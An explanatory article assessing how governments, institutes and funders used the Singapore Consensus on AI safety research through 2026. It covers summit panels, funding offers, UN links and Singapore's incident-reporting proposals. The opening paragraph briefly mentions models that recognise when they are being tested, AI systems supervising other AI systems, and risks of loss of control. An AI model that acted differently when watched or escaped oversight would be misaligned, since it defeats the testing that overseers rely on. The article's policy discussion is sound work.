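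Work on present harms sometimes also helps with extreme ones, which reduces the conflict between the two aims. Developers can filter both abuse images and instructions for biological weapons out of training data, and a shared system for reporting incidents would be useful for both small and large accidents. But work on fake images will do little to explain how to test a model that recognises when it is being tested, or how to check an AI system that supervises other AI systems. Teo's political argument is harder to assess because she gave no examples of governments that began by cooperating on harmful images or cybersecurity and went on to cooperate on extreme risks.

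## Use by governments, institutes, funders and researchers

Nearly all the known uses of the Singapore Consensus up to November 2026 are mentions, and Josephine Teo, the minister whose government hosts the meetings, made most of them. Mentions are weak evidence of influence, because a minister can mention the document in a speech without committing to anything. A research institute that organises its own work by the document's three areas is better evidence, since it has at least borrowed something from the document. The best evidence would be a decision on money, standards or research whose makers cite the document as a reason.

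### The India summit of February 2026

The Consensus came up in at least two sessions of the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 20 February. Lee Tiedrich, a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, moderated a morning panel with Teo, Bengio and Adam Beaumont, director of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Tiedrich told Teo that Singapore had been "at the forefront of AI governance", citing the Consensus and an ASEAN guide, and asked how to turn science into tools that people can use.

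Teo answered with a comparison to aviation, saying that Singapore builds no aircraft but has to care about their safety because so many people pass through its airport. She gave no example of a tool or rule that had come out of the Consensus. She mentioned its priorities only to say that the next scientific exchange would update them, and that systems of several AI agents would probably feature prominently.

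Teo also spoke that day at a UN panel on the role of science in AI governance, where she said in *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo* that Singapore had been "very fortunate" to host the scientific exchange and bring about the Consensus.

Eileen Donahoe's reference to the document, at a session on safety coordination in the late afternoon, is more interesting because she does not speak for Singapore and is not among the contributors to the 2026 edition. According to a summary by Digital Watch, she presented the Consensus and the International AI Safety Report as examples of what "middle powers" and developing countries can contribute. (Middle powers are countries with less weight than the United States or China but enough to affect international rules.)

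The transcript on the same website does not support this. Donahoe argued that middle powers could shape AI practice by pooling resources and using their markets and regulations as leverage, but she did not credit the Consensus to them. She mentioned the two documents later, in a question to Mathias Cormann, the secretary-general of the OECD. After praising the OECD's own principles and its definition of AI, she added that "we now have" the two newer documents as well, and asked him what he had learned from building consensus and putting such frameworks into practice. The summary seems to combine the two passages. The transcript has errors, including several garbled names, but the order of her remarks is clear.

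Cormann did not address the Consensus in his answer. He discussed the OECD principles, which 50 countries follow, and a reporting scheme through which 25 organisations in nine countries had described how they manage AI risks. When Donahoe asked the panel what to prioritise over the next year or two, Teo accepted that any list of priorities like Singapore's is outdated from the moment it appears, according to the Digital Watch transcript. She wanted a second edition. She also wanted better testing tools, because frameworks and guidelines give companies no practical way to show that their products are safe.

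The session's organisers had ties to the Consensus. AI Safety Connect ran the session with an association that Stuart Russell directs, and the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, was among the supporters. Russell and Tegmark both sat on the committee that drafted the Consensus. Cyrus Hodes and Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect later contributed to the 2026 edition.

The summit's official results had little to do with the document's subject. The New Delhi Declaration did not mention frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). IAPS had a contributor to the document's 2026 edition. AI companies' voluntary commitments in New Delhi focused much less on severe risks than those they had made at the Seoul summit in 2024. Tegmark had hoped that by this summit governments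 would be starting to treat AI like biotechnology.

### Offers of funding

Teo (2026) made the strongest public claim about the document's practical use in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, which opened the second exchange on 18 May 2026. She welcomed "offers of funding to support the global research projects prioritised through the Consensus" and hoped that these projects would be a way to move "from dialogue to action".

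She did not say who had made the offers, how much money was involved or whether it was public or private. It is also unclear which projects she meant. The Consensus lists research areas, so a funder would still have to choose the projects.

So far, the only public evidence of these offers is one sentence from the host, and no call for proposals or award is known to have followed from them. Two months after the speech, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the executive summary of the 2026 edition that they hoped it could "inform research funding", but they named no funder there. IMDA's page about the meeting, *International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026), describes a need to speed up investment in safety research, also without naming a funder. The offers may still be genuine, since a funder can easily take more than six months to agree terms and announce a programme.

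Singapore is an obvious candidate to fund the research because it already funds related work. At the morning panel in New Delhi, Teo said the government had made commitments under its National AI R&D Plan and was very interested in responsible AI as an area of fundamental research. She brought up the plan soon after mentioning the coming update of the Consensus, but did not say that either had influenced the other.

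Nanyang Technological University (NTU)'s Digital Trust Centre funds some research on topics that would fit in the Consensus, but this overlap is little evidence of influence. NTU's *Grant Calls* lists 17 winning projects, including work on safeguarding large models and on reducing hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Other winners are studying how to predict ships' fuel consumption and how to monitor incidents in preschools. The centre describes its focus as trust technologies, such as ways to verify identity or analyse data without exposing it, and does not mention the Consensus.

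A joint call for research proposals by two governments would be a natural place to use an internationally agreed list of topics. AI Singapore, a national research programme, has such a call with a South Korean funding agency. AI Singapore's *International Grant Calls* requires projects to match research interests that both sides share. Much of the Consensus could meet that requirement, but so could any other subject the two countries agree on.

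The first fellowship at the Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH), whose staff contributed to both editions, runs from 21 September to 4 December 2026. It pays S$5,000 a month plus housing and travel, according to SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship applications open*. Each project can also receive up to US$30,000 of computing. The mentors include researchers from Oxford, Tsinghua and Fudan, so the fellowship supports the kind of cooperation between Chinese and Western scientists that the Consensus was meant to encourage. However, fellows may also work on governance, which the Consensus leaves out, and there is no sign that the fellowship is funded by the offers Teo mentioned.

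Britain's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend, is a useful comparison because its backers and funding are public. Its funding grew from £15 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to Granted AI (2026), a website about research grants. Australia's AI safety institute and Microsoft also joined. David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, announced the grants at the India summit, three months before Teo spoke of offers.

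Some of this British money may well support topics that also appear in the Consensus. That overlap would not show that the Consensus had influenced the funders, because some of the influence ran from the UK institute to the Consensus. Song and colleagues list the institute's research agenda among their sources for the 2025 document.

### Safety institutes, standards and research papers

AI safety institutes have contributed to the Consensus more visibly than they have used it. Staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and someone from the EU AI Office contributed to the 2026 edition. Singapore's own institute promotes the Consensus on a web page, *Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI)*, which repeats the organisers' description of it as a living document. None of these institutes is known to have chosen a test or started a research programme because of the Consensus.

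In her May speech, Teo announced that Singapore would set up a programme to accredit independent AI testers. Companies that use AI had been asking her government which testers they could trust, and the programme is meant to set standards for testers. The Consensus also covers this area. Bengio and colleagues treat independent testing as a pillar of AI risk management and say the field is still immature. But Teo gave the companies' question as the reason for the programme and did not present the programme as a result of the Consensus.

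The International AI Safety Report has influenced the Consensus more clearly than the Consensus has influenced it. The first edition of the Consensus built on the January 2025 report. IMDA then cited findings from the February 2026 report, including faster progress, the expected spread of agents and growing misuse, as reasons to revise the Consensus. The two documents also still overlap in people, since Stephen Clare, who works on the report, contributed to the 2026 edition of the Consensus. A citation from one document to the other would therefore be weak evidence of how outsiders see either.

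Research papers that make substantial use of the Consensus are hard to find. A search for preprints about it turns up the two editions themselves. Other papers may well cite it in their introductions or reference lists, but usually only as a mention. A researcher would make stronger use of it by sorting a body of work into its three areas, or by citing it as the reason for working on one of its open problems.

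A paper with a similar structure might not have been influenced by the Singapore Consensus, whose drafters took much of its structure from the International AI Safety Report and from safety engineering. A careful author writing about areas of mutual interest would cite Bucknall and colleagues directly rather than the Consensus. The only clear reuse of the classification is in the 2026 edition, which is largely the work of the same group.

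### The link to the United Nations

Singapore has tried to bring the Consensus into the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum in which governments discuss AI with companies, scientists and others. Teo (2025), in *Intervention by Minister Josephine Teo at the High-Level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*, welcomed the forum at its launch in September 2025. At the scientific exchange the following May, she said that the UN Development Programme (UNDP), IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub were working to link the exchange's discussions to the Dialogue. UNDP's Robert Opp contributed to the 2026 edition.

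This is the most definite plan by an international organisation to use the work in Singapore. Teo did not explain what connecting the two would involve, which could range from a briefing for diplomats to a shared text.

The Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. Teo told the meeting that much about AI risks was still unknown and that Singapore had "therefore hosted" the scientific exchange (*Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention at the Global Dialogue*). She spoke separately about working with two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, on common methods for testing generative AI. The news site GovInsider reported her remarks and briefly described the new edition in *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era* (2026). So the exchange came up at the UN, but Teo was again the one who raised it. It would be much stronger evidence of use if the Dialogue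 had decided to adopt some of the research priorities, but there is no report that it did.

### Singapore's proposals of autumn 2026

Singapore's ministers made several proposals in September and October 2026 that overlap with the Consensus. At a forum on China on 24 September, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Teo's ministry, said that countries with different approaches to regulation could still find common ground on evaluating AI and reporting incidents (Lee, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026). His point is close to the Consensus's argument about areas of mutual interest, but it is also common among diplomats.

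Two days later Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly that countries should "explore all options, including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Newspapers called this a proposal, though his wording was slightly weaker. Garekar (2026) explained in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* that a framework convention is a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions for cooperation, like the UN's climate convention. Balakrishnan thought it was too late to ask for a pause in AI development. He suggested that the world might need a body to set common technical standards for AI, and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example of an institution with such functions.

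Two of the risks he named, loss of control and the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, are prominent in the 2026 edition. But the drafters deliberately left out policy, so the document contains no model for a treaty. Garekar also mentioned early efforts by the United States and China to set up a dialogue on AI safety. Scientists from both countries had worked together on the Consensus, but this does not show that their work helped prompt those efforts.

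Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made the proposal closest to the document's content. At an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October, he suggested an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. They would consider a wider framework only after seeing what worked. Wong pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of the leading models comes from their developers, although users also encounter serious failures and near misses that existing rules may not require anyone to report.

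Shared incident reporting is one of the few priorities that Bengio and colleagues say run through all seven of their policy areas. Wong, like the Consensus, took his example from aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents.

Wong's idea has other likely sources. Ministers had discussed incident reporting at Singapore's roundtable in May 2025. In New Delhi, Cormann described a common reporting framework from the Global Partnership on AI, which South Korea and Singapore co-chair, and thought it might grow into an international response centre. Wong asked countries to build on existing efforts, and his pilot is closer to that framework than to a list of research topics. No source connects his proposal or Balakrishnan's to the Consensus, so both are best described as later steps by the same government.

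Wong's pilot would be voluntary. Finland and Norway, which hosted the online meeting, said that expert talks would follow, but they set no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).
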